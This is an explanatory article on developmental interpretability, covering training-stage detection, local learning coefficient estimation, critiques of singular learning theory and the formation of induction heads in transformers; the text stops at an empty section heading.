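# Using Developmental Stages in Training to Decide Where to Look for Mechanisms in Neural Networks

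## What developmental stages are and how they could guide interpretability

Developmental interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts form during training, with the aim of explaining what the finished network does. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training starts with random parameters and adjusts them slightly over many thousands of steps to lower the training loss, which measures how badly the network predicts its training data. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training produces the procedures the model uses to close a bracket or pick the right pronoun. No programmer writes them down, so researchers who want to understand them have to recover them from the network afterwards. This work is called mechanistic interpretability, and most of it examines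 only the finished model.

To look earlier in training, a researcher needs checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved at different training steps. Each model in Pythia, a family of open language models, comes with 154 checkpoints. They are from step 0, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, then every thousandth step up to 143,000 (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*).

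A measurement of the model may change unevenly across checkpoints saved during training. A developmental stage is a period of training in which a measured property of the model changes in one characteristic way. A stated rule fixes where the period begins and ends. The property could be accuracy on a task, how strongly one part of the model behaves in some known way, or the local learning coefficient, which measures how freely the parameters can vary without changing the loss. If the change is fast compared with the length of training, researchers call it a phase transition.

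### Components, ablation and circuits

Most of the models discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token of its input and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. These heads and MLP blocks are the model's components. Each component computes an output from the current vectors and adds it to them, so the final vector for a token is its starting vector plus the outputs of every head and MLP block at that position.

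That design makes a crude experiment easy. Delete one term of the sum, or swap in an average or a value from some other input, let the later layers run as usual, and see how much the predictions suffer. This is ablation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the effect of a set of components S as a difference:

effect of S = M(intact model) − M(model with S replaced)

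where M is some score of the model's performance, such as how strongly it prefers the right answer to a wrong one.

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identified computation. In one much-studied example, which Tigges and colleagues also use, a competent model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To test a proposed circuit, they run the model on this sentence but overwrite everything outside the circuit with values from a sentence altered so that Mary does the giving. If the model still answers "Mary", the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour. Circuits usually explain only part of a behaviour, and Barez and colleagues put the typical share of behavioural variance explained at 60–80%.

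### Two arguments for looking at training

In 2023 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues proposed organising this kind of work around phase transitions. They thought enough of a trained network's contents, though not all, appeared in sudden transitions for these to be a useful guide. They planned to find the periods in which structure forms, study what changed in each, and combine the findings to explain the finished network, much as an embryologist makes sense of an adult organ from how it grew. They also suggested that researchers could use the record of transitions to decide when and where to apply their other tools. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) singled out the boundaries between stages, which it calls milestones. At a milestone some structure or behaviour has just finished forming, so researchers who examine the model there should find it complete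 and, ideally, not yet obscured by what the model learns next.

Naomi Saphra, who studies the training dynamics of language models, had already taken a related position in her 2023 essay for The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*. It compares researchers who study only the final model to naturalists before Darwin, who explained what a trait was for without asking how it arose. A structure in a trained network might be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training that never did anything. Saphra gives an example in a 2025 interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. Some neurons in image classifiers respond strongly to only one class of picture, such as cats. Performance improves when researchers keep these neurons from developing during training, which suggests that the classifier doesn't need them to make good predictions.

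Her essay also gives an example from her own work of how looking only at final models could be misleading. Her coauthors had trained text classifiers repeatedly with different random seeds, and the resulting models fell into clusters that generalised differently. From the final models alone, they couldn't tell whether the runs had ended up in different places or some were just slower to reach the better cluster. They could tell from checkpoints, which showed that models near the middle of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, though some others moved between clusters.

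Saphra proposes running the analysis planned for the final model on several checkpoints as well, which adds work. She is worried about whether an explanation is right, whereas the hope of pointing tools at transitions is to find what to explain with less work. Training history might be excellent for ruling out wrong explanations of an attention head but useless for choosing which head to examine. Saphra also concedes that causal claims require interventions and that some simple claims, such as that a neuron activates on a certain property, need no history. The position paper *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) argues that the extra work is also worthwhile because an account of the training process can apply to any model the process produces, not just one set of weights.

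### When, where and what

If a measurement jumps between training steps 3,000 and 5,000, the jump shows when the measured property changed. A researcher would also like to know when a mechanism formed, which components implement it, and what it computes, but the jump provides very little information about these.

Even dating a circuit requires care. In grokking, a small network fits its training data early and generalises only much later. The circuit responsible for generalising grows gradually through the long plateau before test accuracy jumps, so dating it by the jump would put it too late.

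Training keeps adjusting parameters all over the network, so many components will have changed between steps 3,000 and 5,000 for reasons unrelated to the jump. Barez and colleagues therefore treat the components that changed in a window only as candidates for the mechanism. They also describe a case where looking for an abrupt change in a single component would fail. In controlled settings, many attention heads drift gradually towards the same behaviour, their contributions add up, and the sharp rise appears only in the total.

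A correct location can also become outdated as training continues. Tigges and colleagues followed individual heads of Pythia-160M, a small member of the family, through 300 billion tokens of training. After about 4 billion tokens, head 6 in layer 4 began copying the right name into the answer in sentences like the one about John and Mary. At 30 billion, it abruptly stopped. Head 9 in layer 5, the model's main head for continuing sequences such as the days of the week, lost that role towards the end of training, as head 0 in layer 11 took on more of it. The overall algorithm for the John-and-Mary task stayed much the same throughout. So a researcher who identified the name-copying head when it formed would have learned something true about the algorithm, but would have had the wrong head for the last nine-tenths of training.

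Researchers can identify the right component without knowing what it computes. In the Quanta Magazine interview, Saphra imagines shutting off a neuron and finding that the model becomes bad at French. The neuron may handle French, or it may interact strongly with many other parts of the model, so that interfering with it damages French along with other, unknown abilities. She thinks timing can help, because one would expect a structure and the function it is responsible for to arise together. In one kind of language model, she and her colleagues saw an internal structure develop immediately before a rapid improvement on difficult grammar. This is evidence that the two are linked, but looking for such a link requires a guess about both the structure and the function.

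*Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, by Hoogland and colleagues, describes a stage in a small language model's training during which the local learning coefficient falls. The team could date the fall but called it mysterious. They expected later tools to go beyond detecting when circuits form and show where they form, how they connect and what they implement.

### Measuring whether a detector narrows the search

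To be useful for finding mechanisms, a stage detector must reduce the components, checkpoints or data to examine without discarding the mechanism sought. Two numbers describe how well it does this, the share of candidates it removes and the probability that the mechanism is among those kept. Either is trivial to maximise alone, the first by removing every candidate and the second by removing none.

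Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, worked with Pythia-1B, which has 144 components across 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP block. With 154 checkpoints, there are 22,176 pairs of a component and a checkpoint. If a hypothetical detector selected 10 checkpoints and 29 components, that would leave 290 pairs, or 1.3% of the total.

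Drawing 10 checkpoints and 29 components at random achieves the same 98.7% cut, so a detector is useful only to the extent that it gives a higher survival probability than random selection. If the mechanism consists of three particular heads, the chance that all three are among 29 randomly drawn components is about 0.75%. Larger circuits are even harder to capture in full. The bracket-matching circuit that Ji and colleagues identified in Pythia-1B has 26 components, so a list of 29 could contain all of it only if the list included just three components from outside the circuit.

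Another reason the 1.3% overstates how much a detector narrows the search is that nobody has to search all 22,176 pairs. Someone who wants to understand the finished model can ignore its history and ablate the components of the final checkpoint one at a time. Any detector must beat this baseline. To find candidates for their bracket circuit, Ji and colleagues set the output of each of the 144 components to zero in turn, and also restored components one by one to an ablated model until it recovered 80% of its preference for the correct bracket. Further tests then assigned roles to the 26 components.

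Searching through 290 pairs takes about twice as much work as running 144 ablations. A researcher would save work only by ablating just the 29 components in the final model, which takes 115 fewer ablations, and only if running the detector across the checkpoints took less compute than those 115 ablations. Ablations already take little compute, and approximate methods take even less. One such method, edge attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate the importance of every connection between components from two forward passes through the model and one backward pass. Tigges and colleagues used a refinement of it because the number of passes doesn't grow with the size of the model, whereas it does for the more accurate methods that test connections by direct replacement.

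So we shouldn't expect stages to help much where single ablations already work, but single ablations can badly understate the importance of redundant components. The eight heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B are redundant with one another on the bracket task, and removing all eight together does far more damage than the sum of removing each alone. Searching blindly for such groups is infeasible, since there are about 3.8 trillion ways to choose eight components from 144. Narrowing the candidates to 29 would reduce that to about 4.3 million. In this case, the obvious step of ablating a whole layer's heads together would also find the group. Whether components that form in the same stage tend to work together has to be tested, but if they do, timing could suggest which groups to remove jointly and so reduce the search in a way the baseline can't.

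### What a partial search can assure

The two numbers matter most when we want to show that a model lacks something. Behavioural tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but failing to elicit the capability doesn't show that it is absent, and Barez and colleagues include verifying absence among the tasks that require looking at mechanisms. They also say that fine-grained analysis of the largest models takes a lot of computation and is sometimes intractable. Any inspection of such a model will therefore be partial, and if it finds nothing, how reassuring that is depends on why those parts of the model were chosen for inspection.

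Finding nothing in a shortlist of components is stronger evidence that a mechanism is absent if the shortlist was likely to include it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a harmful mechanism, and inspectors would recognise the mechanism if it were on their shortlist. If such a mechanism would have a 95% chance of making the shortlist, finding nothing lowers the probability that it exists to about 0.6%. With a 50% chance, the probability falls only to about 5%. The share of components removed does not enter this calculation and affects only how much work the inspection takes.

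*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) makes a bolder case for safety. It compares analysing finished models to an autopsy, and argues that researchers who watched mechanisms form could catch the precursors of unsafe behaviour and intervene during training. That may be right, but Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective, because researchers first work out a completed mechanism and then trace it back through saved checkpoints. A survival probability estimated that way comes from mechanisms already found by other means, and the ones an inspector worries about may well be harder to find. Access is also a problem. Saphra notes that even the companies that let outsiders see some of a model's internals rarely share checkpoints from mid-training, without which an outside inspector can't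 look for stages at all.

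## Why singular learning theory predicts stages, and how the learning coefficient is estimated

Researchers can estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) without choosing a task. If they look for stages in a model's accuracy instead, they have to choose one, and can miss structure that serves other tasks. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. The theory concerns Bayesian learning, in which the learner assigns a probability to every parameter setting and revises these probabilities as data come in. It predicts that most of the probability can move abruptly from one region of parameter space to another.

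### Counting the parameters with low loss

Start from a parameter setting w* at a local minimum of the loss, and collect all nearby settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than a small tolerance ε. These settings fill some volume V(ε) of parameter space, which shrinks as the tolerance falls. The LLC, written λ, is the exponent that sets how fast it shrinks. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by the law

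V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that equals 1 in the simplest cases.

Suppose there are two parameters and the loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings with loss below the tolerance ε form a disc of radius √ε, whose area is πε, so λ = 1. If the second term is w₂⁴ instead, w₁ can still range over a distance of about ε^(1/2), but w₂ can range over about ε^(1/4), which is much further when ε is small. The area is then proportional to ε^(3/4), so λ = 3/4. If the loss doesn't depend on w₂, the range of w₂ doesn't shrink as ε does, so w₂ adds 0 to the LLC.

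| Loss near the minimum | Second derivatives at the minimum | Volume is proportional to | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 2 and 2 | ε | 1 |
| 100w₁² + 100w₂² | 200 and 200 | ε | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | 2 and 0 | ε^(3/4) | 3/4 |
| w₁² (w₂ unused) | 2 and 0 | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |

An ordinary bowl-shaped minimum in d dimensions has an LLC of d/2, so twice the LLC is roughly the number of parameters that matter near w*.

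The table shows two differences between the LLC and curvature. Making the bowl a hundred times steeper changes the constant c but not the exponent. The last two losses have identical second derivatives but different LLCs, because second derivatives can be the same whether the loss rises very slowly in a direction or never rises. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to prefer the LLC to measures built on second derivatives. Lau and colleagues also proved that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables, whereas rescaling a network's weights can change the curvature.

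### From volume to a sudden switch

A Bayesian learner that has seen n samples weights each parameter setting by exp(−n × loss), multiplied by its prior probability φ. Adding up the weights in a region W and taking the negative logarithm gives the region's free energy:

F_n(W) = −log ∫_W exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw

where L_n is the average loss on the samples. The region with the lowest free energy holds the most probability.

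A setting whose loss is ε above the region's minimum has its weight cut by a factor of exp(−nε), so only settings within about 1/n of the minimum count for much. According to the volume law (with m = 1), those settings fill a volume proportional to n^(−λ). The integral is therefore roughly exp(−nL_n(w*)) × n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is Watanabe's free energy formula:

F_n(W) ≈ n · L_n(w*) + λ · log n

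The terms left out grow no faster than log log n.

Now take two regions. Region A contains a crude solution, and region B a better one whose loss is lower by 0.01 but whose LLC is higher by 5. Their free energies differ by

F_A − F_B = 0.01n − 5 log n

With little data the second term is larger, so A is more probable. The two terms balance when n = 500 log n, at about n = 4,170, and beyond that B is more probable. The switch is sharp because probabilities depend exponentially on free energy. The odds are about 23,000 to 1 in favour of A at 3,000 samples and about 1,700 to 1 in favour of B at 5,000. The omitted terms can shift the switch slightly. For example, if they lowered A's free energy by 2 relative to B's, the switch would come about 230 samples later.

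With many regions instead of two, the learner can pass through a series of them, each with lower loss and a higher LLC than the one before. Little changes between switches. This is the theoretical reason to look for stages in an LLC curve, and why Hoogland and colleagues place their stage boundaries where the curve is briefly flat.

### Estimating the LLC of a checkpoint

Computing an LLC exactly requires a technique from algebraic geometry that is infeasible for most networks. Lau and colleagues instead estimate it by perturbing the parameters in a controlled way and measuring how much the loss rises.

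They first define a probability distribution over settings close to the checkpoint w*:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The first term in the exponent gives higher probability to settings with low loss. The second keeps the distribution near w* by penalising distance from it, more strongly when γ is larger. Reducing the inverse temperature β weakens the influence of the loss and lets the distribution spread out.

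If the volume law holds and γ is small enough to ignore, the average loss under this distribution exceeds the minimum by λ/(nβ). Multiplying the rise by nβ therefore recovers the LLC:

estimate of λ = nβ × (average loss over the distribution − loss at w*)

Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n because at that temperature the average total loss has the same two leading terms as the free energy. With a million samples, nβ is about 72,400, so an average rise of 0.001 in the loss gives a learning coefficient estimate of about 72.

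Lau and colleagues draw settings from the distribution using stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The sampler starts at w*. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, moves slightly downhill and slightly back towards w*, and adds random noise. Each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training. After many steps, they discard the early part of the chain, in which the loss is still climbing, and average the loss over the rest. In their tests on networks with known LLCs, they discarded the first 90%.

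The estimate depends on settings such as the sampler's step size and the strength of localization. If the steps are too small, the sampler stays too close to w* and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or the chain diverges. Ji and colleagues found signs that the sampler strays too far in Pythia-1B. With too little localization, the sampler may move to a region of lower loss and return a negative LLC, although the true LLC cannot be negative.

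Too much localization has a subtler effect. Along a direction where the loss is (h/2)w², the estimator returns

½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

instead of the correct ½. When nβh is much larger than γ, the difference is negligible. When the curvature h is so small that nβh equals γ, the direction counts for only ¼, and with still less curvature it looks like an unused parameter. So although the LLC itself ignores curvature, its estimate does not. Estimates at finite n describe the landscape at a certain scale, which β and γ set between them. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) likewise treats the estimated coefficient as something that can vary with temperature at finite n, particularly in deep learning.

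Estimating an LLC can also take a lot of compute. In one set of experiments, Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, for 30,000 steps on batches of 512 images. Every 1,000 steps, they estimated the LLC with 3,000 sampling steps on batches of 2,048. Together, the 30 estimates processed about 12 times as many images as the training run. The ratio would be much smaller for a long run with few checkpoints, but this is a lot of compute for a detector meant to save work.

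### Tests against known values

Deep linear networks are stacks of matrices with no nonlinearities between them. They compute only linear functions, but their loss landscapes are degenerate, and mathematicians have worked out their learning coefficients exactly. Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on hundreds of these networks, with up to 100 million parameters, and the estimates closely followed the theoretical values. They tuned the sampler separately for each size of network. The theoretical value is also the smallest LLC among all of a network's global minima, so it is only a lower bound on the true LLC at the randomly generated minima where they made their estimates.

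Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed that uncertainty by generating minima whose individual LLCs they could compute. Plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at typical minima but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. In networks of about 10 million parameters, some step sizes brought its average error at these degenerate minima close to zero, but a significant fraction of the chains then diverged. The best of the five samplers was RMSProp-SGLD, a variant that adapts the step size for each parameter. It worked over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked the LLCs of different networks correctly. It also fails conspicuously when its step size is too large, whereas plain SGLD can return a plausible but wrong estimate.

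Success on deep linear networks may not carry over to other models, because these networks are degenerate in a limited way. Their LLC always equals half the codimension of the set of minima, where the codimension is roughly the number of independent directions that lead out of the set. For w₁² + w₂⁴, half the codimension is 1, but the LLC is 3/4.

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) provides a harder test. It presents an algorithm that computes exact LLCs for a class of two-parameter models, and applies it to small networks whose activation function is a power of the input. SGLD underestimated the LLC in every case where it returned a number. For networks that square their activations, SGLD gave 0.677 for a one-layer network whose true value is 0.75, an error of 9.7%. With five layers,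 it gave 0.006 when the true value is 3/124, or about 0.024, an error of 75.2%. Every run used the same sampler settings, so better tuning would probably have helped.

A stage detector relies on rises and falls in the estimated learning coefficient, so the order of the estimates matters more than their exact values. SGLD ranked the five squaring networks correctly but reversed two of the two-layer networks, estimating 0.081 and 0.093 where the exact values are 0.1875 and 0.15. A change of that size between neighbouring checkpoints could therefore be an artefact, at least with untuned settings.

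Settings tuned on one model may not work on another. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), settings fixed in advance did not transfer to a small network that had grokked. The estimate for the whole model was 157 ± 57, and the estimate for a single dead unit was negative.

The method also relies on a conjecture, which Lau and colleagues have not proved, that the distribution with its soft pull towards w* yields the same coefficient as a strictly bounded neighbourhood. Existing guarantees that SGLD converges assume that gradients don't grow too quickly away from the minimum, and Hitchcock and Hoogland proved that deep linear networks with two or more layers violate the usual forms of this assumption. Even a sampler that converges is likely to have a bias that depends on its step size, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) lists measuring that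 bias as an open problem. The estimates can still be useful, but without these guarantees we have to judge them by tests like these.

### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

Even with perfect estimates, it would be unclear how well the theory applies to neural network training. The free energy formula describes how a Bayesian learner changes as the number of samples, n, grows, whereas gradient descent moves a network from one parameter setting to the next. Training steps also aren't equivalent to samples, since a network may take thousands of steps on a fixed dataset. The two processes may still be connected, because noisy gradient descent with a constant step size often behaves approximately like sampling from a posterior. But Hoogland and colleagues say the general link between the Bayesian process and stages in deep learning is not yet understood, and they use the theory as an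 analogy.

Another mismatch is that the LLC is defined only at a local minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is rarely at one. The sampler can move downhill from such a checkpoint, so the estimate reflects both degeneracy and the learning still to be done. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training by making γ large enough. This is a sensible fix, but a large γ also hides directions of low curvature, as the formula for a single direction shows.

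Falls in the LLC are harder for the theory to explain. In the two-term formula, growing n can move the learner only to a region with lower loss and a higher LLC, because a region with lower loss and a lower LLC would have been preferred from the start. Yet Hoogland and colleagues trained two small transformers, and both went through stages in which the estimated LLC fell. The terms omitted from the formula could produce a fall. Suppose two regions have equal loss, the second has an LLC lower by 5, and the omitted terms count against it by 30, perhaps because it had very little prior probability. The learner moves to the second region when 5 log n reaches 30, at about 400 samples. So falls are compatible with Bayesian learning, but explaining them this way requires information about the omitted terms that nobody has for a real transformer.

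### Skalse's criticism and the replies

In November 2023 Joar Skalse, who had earlier worked on why neural networks generalise, published *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He was attacking the idea that the theory explains why networks with more than enough parameters to memorise their data still do well on new data. On that account, Bayesian learning favours regions with a low LLC, these regions represent simple functions, and simple functions generalise. Skalse objects that nothing in the theory connects a low LLC with a simple function. His example is a polynomial with 15 parameters:

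f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Both f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ fit the single data point (1, 1). The constant is simpler, but Skalse says x⁴ has the lower LLC because there are many ways to keep the long products at zero.

This isn't quite right. If we take each function in turn as the truth, each of the five coefficients contributes ½ at the most degenerate setting, so both functions have an LLC of 5/2. x⁴ has the advantage only through its higher multiplicity, 11 against 7, which affects the free energy through the much weaker log log n term. But his general point holds, and Lau and colleagues give a cleaner example in their reply. Their model has one parameter w between 0 and 1 and computes w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The identity has an LLC of 1/2 and the lookup table 1/16, so this model favours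 the lookup table. The LLC measures how complex a function is for a particular model to represent, so a rise during training doesn't show that the network has begun to compute something more complicated in any absolute sense.

Daniel Murfet, one of Lau's coauthors, replied to Skalse that he thinks the theory comes close to settling how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all. He agreed that it does not settle why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. He added that he saw its value in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure. Skalse's original post had said the theory might well help with those, so the two did not really disagree about the part that matters for finding stages.

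Two of Skalse's other objections matter here. The theorems describe the limit of infinite data, and they assume that the loss is analytic, a strong form of smoothness that networks with the common ReLU activation lack. His example is the loss min(|x|, |y|), which is zero along both axes. The low-loss settings form a thin strip along each axis, so a neighbourhood of the origin, where the strips cross, contains only about twice as much low-loss volume as a neighbourhood elsewhere on an axis. More data doesn't change that ratio, so the origin never comes to dominate. Another critical essay, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, adds that in models with very many parameters the formula's error at finite n could be enormous. Murfet replies that we can only find out by experiment how well the approximation works. He said it had worked surprisingly well with fairly little data in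 a toy model, but called its usefulness for large language models an open question.

Skalse did not object to treating gradient descent as Bayesian learning, because he thinks the two behave similarly in practice. Murfet said he probably saw a bigger difference between the two than Skalse did. Another commenter also thought people underestimated this difference, citing networks that sometimes memorise modular addition even though they can learn the general rule.

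### Bayesian and trained transitions compared

The toy model Murfet had in mind is a tiny network that squeezes several features into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs them. Its weights, when plotted, form polygons that tend to gain corners as training proceeds. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies this model. According to Hoogland and colleagues' summary, both Bayesian inference and gradient descent switched rapidly between ways of encoding the features, and the estimated LLC changed suddenly when they did. During training, the loss fell in steps while the LLC rose in steps, the pattern the free energy formula predicts for a growing dataset. This is the best evidence that the analogy can work, though it comes from a very small model.

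Grokking, or delayed generalisation, shows a limit of the analogy. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer networks with squared activations that learn addition modulo a prime p. It derives an exact LLC for typical solutions of moderate width. Each hidden unit has 3p weights, one of which is redundant because rescaling the others can compensate for it, so each unit adds (3p − 1)/2 to the LLC, or 79 when p = 53. Under further conditions, only the distinct units that the solution uses count, which suggests one way for the LLC to fall during training: the network finds a solution with fewer distinct units.

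In Cullen and colleagues' account, the network moves from a memorising region with a higher LLC to a generalising region with a lower one. LLC curves that they estimated from training data alone tracked the onset of generalisation, so the LLC could help detect it even without a test set. But the dataset doesn't change during the run, so the formula ranks the two regions the same way at every step. The formula can explain why the generalising solution is preferable, but when the network reaches it depends on gradient descent, so Cullen and colleagues treat these as separate questions.

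Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to use the free energy to predict the timing of transitions as well. Lakkapragada borrowed a hypothesis from the chemistry of reaction rates, that the time to grok depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked, and their grokking times followed the expected trend, but the fit was poor. In a second experiment, on 60 toy models of superposition, the trend was positive or negative depending on the rule for detecting a transition, and Lakkapragada judged the result inconclusive.

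A weak relationship isn't surprising. In chemistry, the rate of a reaction depends on the height of the energy barrier between two states and isn't determined by the difference in their energies. Lakkapragada suggests future work on a principled way to estimate such barriers between regions of parameter space.

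## Transitions found by watching a known mechanism form

A researcher who already knows what a mechanism looks like can find when it forms during training without any theory of learning. The researcher devises a score that is high when the mechanism is present, computes it at every checkpoint, and sees when it rises. This is how researchers found the best-known transition in language models, the formation of induction heads.

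### The induction circuit

Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again. A model can guess "Dursley" by copying what followed "Mrs" the last time. An induction head is an attention head that does this for any pair of tokens. Given [A][B] ... [A], it raises the probability of [B]. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, and the two form the induction circuit.

Every attention head computes a query, a key and a value at each position. The better the query at one position matches the key at an earlier one, the more the head attends to that earlier position and the more of its value it carries over. On the sequence [A][B] ... [A], the circuit works like this:

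1. At B, a previous-token head in an early layer attends one place back and adds information about A to B's vector. That vector now encodes both the token B and the fact that A came before it.
2. At the second A, the induction head computes a query from the current token.
3. At B, the induction head computes a key from the information that the previous-token head added. The query matches this key, so the induction head attends to B.
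4. The value at B encodes the token B, and the induction head's output makes B a more likely prediction.

A head in the first layer can't do this alone, because its attention depends only on the vectors at two positions, and B's vector starts out with no information about the token before it. This is why ordinary one-layer transformers don't form induction heads.

### The bump in the loss

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked induction heads through the training of 34 transformers. The small models had one to six layers, some with MLP blocks and some without, and the team saved 200 snapshots of each, one every 50 steps over about 10 billion tokens. Six larger models, with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, had only 14 or 15 snapshots each.

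The test for induction heads runs each model on 25 random tokens repeated four times. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes to tokens that came right after earlier occurrences of the current token. Because the tokens are random, a head can't score well by relying on familiar phrases. To count as an induction head, it must also raise the probability of the token it attends to.

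"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets more context, by subtracting the loss at the 500th token of a text from the loss at the 50th. Early in training the difference was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). It then rose abruptly to about 0.4 and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gave the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. The rise came between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, or between 1 and 3 billion in the small models.

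Prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same window. The training loss curve also had a visible bump there, where the loss briefly fell unusually fast. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

The team also compared the model's predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after the window. The later model was better at completing "Dursleys" when the name came up again. But it was worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before and an induction head would predict it again.

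All this could still be a coincidence of timing. Models may learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would enable induction heads and many other mechanisms at once. Most of the larger models also had only one snapshot between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, so events that happened at different times could appear simultaneous.

Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. They replaced the key k_j at each position j with a mixture of that key and the one before it:

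new k_j = s · k_j + (1 − s) · k_(j−1)

where s is a learned number between 0 and 1 for each head. The mixture does the work of the previous-token head, so one layer is enough. One-layer models with this change went through the transition, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual.

They also ablated individual heads in the small models at every snapshot, more than 50,000 ablations in all. In models without MLP blocks, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. The results are harder to interpret in models with MLP blocks, because removing a head can disturb a later block that has nothing to do with induction. They did not run these ablations on the larger models, where the compute needed to ablate every head grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model a thousand times larger needs about 10,000 times as much compute at each snapshot.

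Their own grading of the evidence falls off accordingly:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Olsson et al. were also more confident that induction heads account for most in-context learning at the transition than at the end of training, because other mechanisms could take over after the transition while the in-context learning score stays flat.

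### Clamping parts of the circuit

Barez and colleagues point out that ablating an induction head in a finished model shows that the behaviour depends on the head in that model, but not that the capability developed because the circuit formed. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) went further in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* by intervening on separate parts of the circuit during training.

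In one experiment, a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks learns a small matching task. Each input shows two handwritten characters with labels, then one of the characters again, and the model must give its label. The labels change at random between inputs, so memorising them doesn't help. At first the model guesses between the two labels it has just seen and is right half the time. Then induction heads form and accuracy jumps to 99.99%.

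A toy model shows how such a jump can arise. Suppose that the output is a product of three learned numbers, abc, and that the target is 1. With a loss of ½(1 − abc)², gradient descent changes a at the rate

(1 − abc) · bc

If a, b and c all start at 0.1, a starts to grow at a rate of about 0.01. Progress is slow until all three have grown, and then each speeds up the others. If we hold b and c at 1 instead, a starts to grow at a rate of 0.9 and the loss falls smoothly with no plateau. A sudden transition can therefore come from parts that would each learn smoothly if the others were already in place.

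Singh and colleagues looked for such parts in the transformer with a method they call clamping. Throughout training, they replaced the results of some steps of the circuit with ideal ones and let the model learn the rest. When they supplied only the previous-token head's attention, the transition kept much the same shape. Supplying everything that head does shortened the transition from about 200,000 iterations to 75,000 but did not eliminate it. When the model only had to learn to copy the label, the loss fell smoothly. They concluded that the transition comes from three interacting parts: the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys, and copying.

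They then made the task harder by adding either characters or labels, and both changes delayed the visible transition. Clamping showed that extra characters slowed the matching but not the copying, while extra labels slowed the copying but not the matching. Comparing when the transitions happened would not have distinguished these causes.

Singh and colleagues also tested how well the model could copy at each saved checkpoint of an ordinary run, by inserting the ideal attention pattern and measuring the loss. Copying seemed to arrive suddenly in this test, although it had developed smoothly under clamping. In an ordinary run, the model gets little benefit from copying until its attention reaches the right label, so copying develops only once the other parts are in place.

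*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) also isolates what a transition needs, by tracking 19 pseudo-parameters (quantities that describe a small model's computation) as the model trains on an in-context task. Three of them together make up an induction head, and their growth drives the drop in loss. When only those three were allowed to change during training, the dynamics were very similar and the induction head formed slightly sooner.

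Clamping is hard to set up because researchers must retrain the model and understand the circuit well enough to write down what each step should produce. Retraining was easy here, since an ordinary run took seven minutes on a 2018 laptop.

### Suppressing syntactic attention

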